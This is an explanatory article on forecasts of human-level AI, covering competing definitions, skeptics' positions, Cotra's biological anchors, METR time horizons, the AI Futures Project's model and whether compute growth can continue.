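# Skepticism about human-level AI this century: why people dismiss it and how their reasons hold up

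## What is being doubted, and by whom

Skepticism about human-level AI is doubt that machines will match people across the whole range of intellectual work, either ever or by some particular date. Alan Turing was already answering objections to thinking machines in 1950. For decades people argued over whether such machines could exist before 2100, but by late 2026 the argument was mostly about the next few years. 80,000 Hours (2025), a career-advice organization that takes AI risk seriously, said the dispute had moved from whether human-level AI was possible this century to whether it was a few years or thirty years away. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast for general AI went from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years, according to a chart that the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

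Some of the disagreement that remains is about facts. Some of it exists only because "human-level AI" can mean several different events.

### Four milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the loosest of the terms. It means, roughly, AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work people can do, but almost everyone who uses the term sets the standard differently. 80,000 Hours asks for systems that can reliably replace humans on a wide range of tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, asks for AI as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, asks for human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He has also proposed an "Einstein test", which most human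 professionals would fail. The tester gives a system only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and sees whether it derives, unprompted, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity (程, 2026, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*).

The term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, who define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Every task" includes physical work such as fitting a boiler, so HLMI is usually a stricter standard than AGI. Grace and colleagues also ask about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when every occupation could be fully automated. For both questions, they tell respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

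Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, so it is defined mainly by its effects. Ord's examples are AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He also counts AI that could take over from humanity if its aims went wrong, which is a capability rather than an effect.

Suppose a company releases a model on Monday that can do all the work of an insurance claims office, better than the staff and for less money. No insurer has bought it yet, because insurers have contracts to run down, regulators to satisfy and thirty-year-old software to connect. The office's jobs are now automatable, but nobody has lost one. Now suppose the model can do every desk job in the economy. By most definitions that is AGI, but HLMI also requires a good enough robot. If that robot exists too,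 HLMI and FAOL have both arrived. Transformative AI has not, because Tuesday's economic statistics will still look like last week's. One observer could then say that AI is here and another that nothing has happened, even though they agree on the facts.

Something like this happened in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, took the company's president to mean that AGI had been achieved. Brockman's wording, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), was softer. He said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks it has become a marketing term. Three days after the launch, an OpenAI executive described AGI as 80% done, with an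 internal system due by the end of the year, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*. Australian specialists disputed the claim that the "AGI era" had arrived in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

Ord thinks "AGI" is a useful term even though it is vague. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can't name the step at which they entered it, but it was worth planning for when they were still in the valley. The systems of early 2026 fell short of his own standard for AGI, though he grants that it was already debatable whether they had reached the cloud.

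Even a careful definition of human-level AI can shift a forecast by years. Two researchers were asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 about AI that could replace remote workers. Tamay Besiroglu said his answer depended on whether the AI must do literally everything those workers do, or most of it. His colleague Ege Erdil had meant literally everything.

### What a timeline is

A timeline is a forecast of when a milestone arrives, and it is best given as the probability F(y) that the milestone arrives before each year y. F never decreases over time, but it may never reach 100%, because a forecaster can assign some probability to "never". The usual summary is the median, the year at which F reaches 50%. An average would not work because even a tiny probability of "never" makes it infinite.

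"I expect AGI after 2100" means that F(2100) is below 50%, while "I give it under 1% before 2100" means that F(2100) is below 1%. Anyone who holds the second view must also hold the first, but someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI before 2100 holds only the first. Showing that an optimistic forecast relies on shaky assumptions might bring someone down from 70% to 40%, but getting below 1% requires positive reasons to think that nearly every route to AGI will fail for the rest of the century.

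Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which Ord discusses, shows how much uncertainty is lost when a forecast is reduced to a single year. The most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. By US presidential term, he put 28% on the current one, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. Journalists who reported this as "AI in 2030" gave the median correctly, but a reader would have taken it to mean something like "between 2029 and 2031". Ord's own distribution, for transformative AI, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval that runs from 3 years to 100. He suspects that a fair amount of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions, with one stressing that the world could change within a few years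 and another that it will more likely take ten or twenty.

### Five kinds of doubt

The strongest form of skepticism holds that human-level AI will certainly never be built. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith defended this view in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that nobody can model the human mind mathematically well enough to build a machine that equals it.

Others accept that human-level AI is possible but deny that it will arrive this century. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter allowed in 2008 that machines might reach it someday, though he said, "I doubt it will happen in the next couple of centuries." He publicly changed his mind in 2023, but others still hold this view. In 2025, Erdil wrote for the research institute Epoch AI and named the economist William Nordhaus as someone who thinks human-level AI may be more than a hundred years away.

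Erdil himself was then the best-known spokesman for a milder doubt, that human-level AI is coming but probably not within a decade or two. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work was 2045, about 20 years away, though he gave a 30% chance that it would happen within ten years. He also thought that broad automation, once it came, could set off explosive economic growth.

Other skeptics doubt that current methods will lead to human-level AI. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that the current approach is fatally flawed and that the field needs new ideas, as 80,000 Hours reported in June 2025. Those ideas might take two years or fifty, so his argument alone doesn't set a date. In October 2025 the writer Yarrow Bouchard argued that large language models, the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT, will not scale up to AGI, and also put the chance of AGI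 by 2032 at well under 0.1%.

Finally, some people expect very capable AI but deny that it will change much quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They could accept everything in the insurance example and still predict that life will stay ordinary for a long time.

One person can hold several of these views, and a good reply to one may not answer the others. For example, persuading Landgrebe and Smith that a machine could in principle equal the mind would not give Chollet a reason to think that today's methods will produce such a machine.

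### Opinion in late 2026

AI systems by then could carry out long pieces of technical work without help. The evaluation group METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic, a leading AI company, that by July its model Claude wrote 80% of the company's code. By then an OpenAI model had also disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. It used no mathematical software, though Wiblin noted that the ingredients of the proof were already in the literature.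 AI did less well at messy work with no automatic check on success. In July Wiblin judged it still pretty bad at things like running a café or a shop.

The serious forecast with the shortest timeline came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think that, unless someone deliberately slows development, 2027 will likely bring a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning roughly that an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because the group fed its models a METR estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares most of the group's worries, thought the forecast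 had moved in the right direction but that some of the reaction was excessive. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under".

Erdil has revised his date too. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo published on November 27, gives Erdil's median for "full automation" as 2040. His earlier date of 2045 was for remote work only. If "full automation" also includes physical work, as it seems to, he has moved his forecast by more than five years.

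| Forecaster | Date of statement | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, as reported by Kanchwala | October 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Two to three years |
| Ord, in Forethought | Early 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
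| Bouchard | October 2025 | AGI that learns as efficiently and works as reliably as a person | Under 0.1% by 2032 |

The rows do not measure the same thing, which explains part of the gap between the first and the last. Lifland and colleagues are at least 350 times more confident than Bouchard, even though their forecast is for an earlier date. Bouchard requires a system that can learn from a single example wherever a person can, and a model might automate office work without that ability. But Bouchard also holds that only such a system could plausibly automate all human labor, so most of the gap must come from a real disagreement about what present methods can do.

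Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than their medians suggest. They differ mainly over whether AI that improves its own software could advance rapidly without much new hardware or data. Erdil gives that a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot, including that either probability is high enough to need a plan.

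Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers and computer scientists, are blunter. On November 4, in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, they called the expectation that AI companies will soon achieve AGI "baseless", since nobody knows how to build it. They are criticizing other people's evidence and do not say that AGI is impossible. Their reasoning also counts against confident predictions that AGI is far off, because someone who doesn't know how it will be built is poorly placed to say that it will take fifty years.

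Forecasts have moved both later and earlier. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compared the forecasts of fifteen people and groups, using a roughly shared definition. Several moved their dates later during 2025, including Kokotajlo, the Metaculus community and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Everyone who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. By July, according to Wiblin, predictions within the AI industry for the arrival of superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) ranged from 2028 to 25 years away.

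## How growth in computing power becomes a forecast

The main quantitative argument for human-level AI this century is based on growth in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that computers perform to train a model. Forecasters estimate how much training compute human-level AI would need, measure how much the largest projects use and how fast that amount is growing, and calculate when those projects will reach the required amount.

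Developers also get more out of each operation every year, because researchers find better methods. Forecasters therefore track effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If 2026 methods need a tenth of the computation that 2020 methods needed for the same result, a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 counts as 10^26 FLOP in 2020 terms.

### The formula

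Suppose the largest project has an amount A of effective compute, and that amount grows by a factor g each year. After t years it will be A × g^t. Setting this equal to the amount needed, N, and solving for t gives:

years = log(N / A) / log(g)

In 2020 the largest training runs used about 10^23 FLOP. If human-level AI required 10^35 FLOP, an illustrative figure, effective compute would have to grow by a factor of 10^12. At 3.6 times a year, that would take about 22 years, until 2042. At 10.7 times a year, it would take about 12 years, until 2032. Forecasters around 2020 assumed roughly the slower rate, but later data showed the faster one.

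The formula uses the logarithm of the computing requirement, so even a large mistake about the requirement moves the date only modestly. If human-level AI needs a thousand times more than 10^35, it arrives about five years later at the slower growth rate and three years later at the faster one. Mistaking one growth rate for the other moves the date by ten years.

The formula implies that effective compute will stay below 10^35 until 2100 only if growth from 2020 on averages less than 1.41 times a year, which is a doubling every two years. If growth ran at 10.7 times a year from 2020 to 2026, more than six of the twelve orders of magnitude have already been covered, and the average for the rest of the century would have to stay below 1.2. Someone who doubts human-level AI this century therefore has to expect growth to slow that much, or believe that the requirement is far above 10^35 or that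 no amount of computation would be enough with methods like today's.

### From Moravec to biological anchors

N is hard to estimate because nobody has built a human-level AI and measured how much computing it needs. Forecasters usually estimate it from biology instead. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec started with roughly how much computing engineers needed to copy what the retina does, such as detecting edges and motion. He scaled that figure up to the size of the whole brain and got about 10^13 operations per second. From the falling price of computing, he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030.

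Supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power early, around 2002, but human-level AI did not follow. A computer fast enough to run a mind is of little use without the program, and Moravec's comparison did not include the computation needed to create that program. Machine learning offers a way to estimate this, because developers create the program by training it, and the computation used in training can be measured in FLOP.

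Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with the methods of 2020. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), uses six "biological anchors", each of which starts from a different biological quantity.

Most of them rely on an estimate of the brain's processing rate by Cotra's colleague Joseph Carlsmith. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second. That makes roughly 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. The estimate also depends on how many FLOP it takes to reproduce what a synapse does with one signal. Carlsmith's range for the whole brain was 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, and he thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. Cotra also centered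 her estimate on 10^15, then raised it to 10^16 for an AI model because she guessed that software designed by people in 2020 was less efficient than the brain.

#### The six anchors

Cotra gave the most weight to three "neural network" anchors. In these, the model runs at 10^16 FLOP per second and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. That is slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Extrapolating from existing models, it would need about 10^13 training examples. What separates the three anchors is the "effective horizon length", meaning how long the model has to act before it gets a meaningful signal of how well it did. A model that learns to predict the next word gets a signal almost at once. One that learns to run research projects might wait a year. So:

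training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

For a horizon of about nine hours (roughly 32,000 seconds), the central values multiply to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra's calculation with full probability distributions gives a result about ten times higher. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

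The genome anchor keeps the brain's processing rate but assumes the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution searched through small genomes that grow into large brains, and researchers might do something similar.

The lifetime anchor is based on the assumption that training an AI is like raising a person. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand because AI models learn much less efficiently than people. The language model GPT-3 trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. She then reduced the probability of very low computing requirements, because AlphaStar's training had cost only about $1 million and some company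 would surely have spent slightly more if that were enough.

The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra took the average ancestor to be about as computationally powerful as a nematode, a tiny worm, with 10^21 of them alive at any time and each performing 10^4 FLOP per second. Over 10^16 seconds that makes 10^41 FLOP. (Some later summaries give 10^45, but 10^41 is the figure in the report.)

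The table gives each anchor's median and the probability Cotra assigned to that anchor. The last two columns show the formula's results for a starting point of 10^23 FLOP in 2020, assuming growth never slows.

| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight | Year reached at 3.6× | Year reached at 10.7× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 2034 | 2028 |
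| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 2039 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% | – | – |

The three anchors that require the least computation together have 35% of the weight. Adding half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30% brings the total to 50%, so the median of the whole distribution is close to that anchor's median.

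Cotra's median date was later than the table's 2041 because she expected growth to slow. In her model, spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles about every two years. The price of computing halves every two and a half years, and better methods halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years. Together, these trends increase the effective computing power of the largest run about 2.5 times a year after 2025. Scott Alexander's summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These are the chances that somebody could afford the training run by each date. Data or testing might delay transformative AI itself, and a cheaper route might bring it forward. Cotra guessed that these effects roughly cancelled out and rounded the median to 2050. She found medians from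 2040 to 2080 plausible.

If even the evolution anchor falls short, the report's model assumes that transformative AI will not arrive before 2100. Cotra gave this a 10% chance and thought 25% was defensible, but she didn't see how anyone could defend 50%. Machines had already learned to recognize objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution took to produce those abilities. AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than evolution did in one second of animal history.

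### What scaling laws add

All this assumes that a model trained with more compute will be more capable. The evidence comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and training compute. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls by about 11% each time compute grows tenfold. Some of the trends they measured held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Developers could therefore predict how well a large model would do at this task before training it.

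Cotra used scaling laws more narrowly, to estimate how many training examples a brain-sized model would need. Published estimates of the exponent linking data to model size ranged from 0.37 to 1.39, and she chose about 0.8. Her largest anchors also extend this relationship to models far bigger than any researchers had measured.

Scaling laws do not predict what a model with a given prediction error will be able to do. An 11% drop in error might bring a new skill or none that anyone notices. No scaling law identifies the point on the curve where human-level ability begins, so that point has to come from the anchors. A person can consistently accept every published scaling law and still doubt that the curve reaches human-level AI at 10^35 FLOP, or at any other amount of computation.

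Lewis (2026) makes the more basic complaint in *General capability* that AI capability has no good scale. Each extra degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but each extra point on an AI benchmark isn't a fixed increase in capability. A straight line on a chart may therefore reflect the choice of measure as much as AI capability itself. This counts equally against claims that progress is exponential and claims that it has stalled.

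Even so, the prediction that more compute would make AI more capable has held up well since 2020. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a retrospective on Cotra's report, Alexander attributes AI's progress since then largely to computing power and the giant data centers that supply it. He had found Cotra's approach deeply unintuitive when the report came out.

### What went wrong with the 2050 forecast

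By early 2026, a date in the 2050s seemed late to most people who made such forecasts. The date itself is still untested because nobody has built transformative AI, but people have since measured the forecast's inputs.

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) had already presented a successor to Cotra's model, in which AI speeds up its own development. As training runs grow, AI can do a larger share of economically valuable tasks, including designing chips and algorithms, and effective compute then grows faster. An important input is how much more effective compute it takes to get from an AI that can do the easiest fifth of tasks to one that can do them all. Davidson's central estimate was four orders of magnitude. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of the model, AI goes from the first level to the second in about three years and becomes significantly superhuman less than a year later. The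 model put full automation of the economy in the early 2040s.

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's model with data from Epoch AI, and Alexander applies the comparison to both Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts. They had effective compute growing by a factor of about 3.6 a year, while Epoch's data gave 10.7. (Crox's own figures for Davidson's model were 2.5 and about 12.) Both forecasts were close on spending and the price of computing. Their largest error was on algorithmic progress, the gain from better methods. They expected about 30% a year, but it was about 200%. A smaller error was leaving out the increasing length of training runs. A year-end review by Epoch AI described the trend in algorithmic progress in terms of money, estimating that new training techniques and better data make models three times cheaper to develop each year.

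Cotra's figure came mainly from a single 2020 study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match the best system of 2012 had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She suspected that progress on a transformative model would be slower, since researchers can't directly optimize something nobody has built, so she lengthened the halving time to between two and three years. Without that adjustment, the study's rate would have been about 1.7 times a year, still well short of 3. Later research found that the measured pace varies about tenfold between easy tasks with little left to gain and tasks at the frontier. Alexander stresses that Cotra was open about all this. She wrote in her report that, of its four main components, algorithmic progress was the one she had "spent the least time thinking about".

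Raising algorithmic progress from 1.3 to 3 times a year, with everything else unchanged, increases total growth from 3.6 to about 8.3 times a year. The worked example then takes 13 years instead of 22, which moves the forecast from 2042 to 2033.

Outside forecasters predicted spending on AI training less accurately than Cotra did. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament that included superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range questions. Cotra had allowed for a $1 billion training run by 2025. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive run by 2024 was $35 million. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost an estimated $400 million to train.

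Crox also re-ran Davidson's model with new inputs and got full automation around 2030. Alexander describes this as the result of using Epoch's numbers, but Epoch's measured growth rates alone only moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Crox cutting the effective compute needed for full automation by a factor of 5,000, from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. He based that cut on a judgment that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work of AI research, a figure he admitted was hard to ground in evidence.

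### Do the anchors tell us anything?

Critics had attacked Cotra's report long before anyone could check its inputs. One of them, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected human-level AI sooner than Cotra did. In a 2021 essay he called biological comparisons "the trick that never works". He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that knowing how much a brain uses doesn't help you estimate how much an AI needs. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. In 1900, no amount of material would have let an engineer build an airplane, but by 1920 engineers had learned how.

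Alexander thinks events have mostly supported Cotra on this. No new paradigm has replaced the one she extrapolated, and progress has stayed smooth enough to measure. He says the stranger anchors hardly matter, because the high and low ones cancel out and the forecast barely changes if you keep only the medium-horizon one. He does think Yudkowsky has a sound argument for expecting AI before 2050, which is that if the current approach was going to take that long, people would probably find a better one first.

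A published reply to Alexander disputes most of this. It points out that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the one before. Much of the recent progress came from letting models do more computation while they answer, which Cotra's model didn't count, and the reply argues that this is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. It also rejects the defense that the extremes cancel out, because rough estimates work when each guess is off by a factor of two or so, but a method that relies heavily on counting the neurons of ancient worms might be wrong in the middle too. Finally, it argues that forecasts should be judged by their accuracy and that Yudkowsky's was better.

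The reply correctly identifies a real omission, the extra computation that models use when answering. Whether this counts as a new paradigm depends partly on how the term is defined, since the models that use it are still large neural networks that developers train at great expense. Yudkowsky's main objection also stands, because nothing since 2020 has shown that the computation required for human-level AI is close to any biological quantity.

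But the forecast depends less on the anchors' accuracy than the objection implies. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, by Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky, accepts most of the specific criticisms and defends the method as a way to set limits on the date. The smallest and largest anchors in the table are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, but growth of 10.7 times a year would cover that range in less than thirteen years. If growth continued for that long, even a large error about biology would hardly affect whether the forecast fell within this century. The anchors are also becoming testable. At the faster rate, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median in about 2025 without producing transformative AI, which is some evidence against that anchor, though Cotra had given it only 5% weight. At the same rate, effective compute would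 reach the short-horizon anchor's median in about 2028.

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued instead that the long report depended on a few inputs that were little more than guesses. The main one was that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. If computing power grows for long enough, it eventually passes any threshold. Alexander finds this objection weak because we seem on track to reach AGI before Moore's law runs out. But Nostalgebraist also mentioned, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image recognition, and this input turned out to be the one that made the report's overall forecast wrong.

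This is the better of the two objections, but it shows only that the model deserved wider error bars. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, made the same point more formally. He said Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress instead of ranges. As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. But wider error bars allow for earlier dates as well as later ones, and this particular guess had made the forecast too late. Alexander complains that many critics went from "the model could be wrong" to "so nothing unusual will happen", which doesn't follow.

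### Measuring tasks instead of brains

Newer forecasts rely less on the brain and more on what AI systems can already do. Their best-known source is METR's series of time horizons. METR gave the same tasks, mostly in software, to AI models and to people with relevant expertise, and timed the people. Models usually succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer. A model with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person five hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works.

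Cotra and METR use "horizon" to mean different things. Cotra's horizon is the time a model has to wait for feedback during training, and METR's is the length of the tasks a finished model can do. Alexander thinks METR's results rule out the shortest of Cotra's horizons, but a model could learn from quick feedback and still end up able to do long tasks.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that it had been doubling every seven months. By January 2026, when AXRP discussed the method with one of its creators in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes. The November METR update that gave the 27-hour figure, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase every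 year. An earlier analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, had already found the tenfold rate and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened as of November.

The formula also works with task length in place of FLOP. Going from 27 hours to a working month of about 170 hours takes 2.7 doublings, so at the current pace models would get there in the autumn of 2027. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, which gives the autumn of 2028. These extrapolations need no theory of the brain, but using them to forecast human-level AI still means deciding which task length amounts to it, a problem similar to estimating how much computation it requires.

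The measurements have other limits. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a checkable result, which a lot of real work lacks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to citing a benchmark of software tasks as evidence that AI will soon replace knowledge workers in general. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI capabilities on three measures, but all three lean toward programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately trained models in those fields, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Long tasks are also expensive to build and time. In February METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, so they are of little help in measuring a model with a longer horizon.

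The relationship between task length and compute is also uncertain. At OpenAI, research computing and time horizons both grew roughly exponentially between 2018 and 2025. If the growth in computing caused the growth in time horizons, slower growth in computing would slow the horizon trend too, and the newer method would depend on the same growth as the older one.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model, which produced some of the earliest dates in late 2026, combines the two approaches. Like Cotra's, it projects when effective compute will reach a required level, but it estimates that level from the performance of existing AI systems. Its first milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

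The original version used METR's time horizons to set the requirement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say this had "huge weaknesses". They don't know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and the answer can change the predicted date enormously. In August 2026 they therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, based on revenue and on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

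They prefer coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so in a simplified version of the forecast they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

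Present-day uplift is disputed. A METR study measured it at between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees put it at about 4 in a survey, which the forecasters suspect is too high. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives a forecast of autumn 2027, and an uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030. Nostalgebraist's complaint about guessed inputs applies here too, but the full range of disputed values changes the forecast by less than three years, and a longer doubling time would change it more.

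All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues call a somewhat encouraging sign. The agreement is only a limited check, because the methods differ in just one part of the model. The forecasters also disagreed about the overall result. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, with a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 90% chance by October 2070.

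The model then failed a test within three months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI progress at the company was running at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had accelerated progress by about 1.7 times. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion. Their new forecasts keep only the model runs that match METR's estimate and add several simpler extrapolations, most of which point to 2027 or 2028.

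So the forecast was again too slow, but outsiders cannot easily check the evidence for the correction because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR also said that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in more than one way.

If AI accelerates progress, g in the formula is no longer constant. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Six years earlier, her report put the median for a lesser milestone at 2050. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. Computing power could limit progress, because researchers need computers to run experiments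 and AI can multiply the researchers without adding computers. He thinks a doubling of the pace without hitting that limit rules out the strongest versions of this worry, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

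## Whether the growth in computing power can continue

Skeptics correctly point out that no exponential trend lasts forever. They add that growth in computing power may end before AI reaches human level, in which case a forecast based on that growth will fail, however well it fits the past. Whether this happens depends on which limit on growth is reached first, when it is reached, and how much growth is still possible afterward.

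### Electricity, chips and data

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Sevilla and colleagues published in August 2024, is the best-known attempt to work out whether computing power can keep growing at its recent pace. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phone use or human genome sequencing grew at their peaks. The researchers examined four possible limits: electricity, chip production, training data, and the "latency wall", a limit on training speed caused by unavoidable delays in the computation. They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder reported that power and chips were the biggest obstacles to reaching it.

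Two years later, supply is growing a little more slowly than the study's fourfold rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. A 10,000-fold increase takes 6.6 years at fourfold growth, 7.8 years at 3.3-fold and ten years at 2.5-fold. If training runs grew only as fast as chip sales, they would reach the study's 2030 milestone about three years late.

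For a while, the leading AI companies can increase their computing power faster than the world's total grows by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If their use grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it by about 2028. After that, their use could grow only as fast as the total. They also need chips to serve customers, and Epoch found in May 2026 that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

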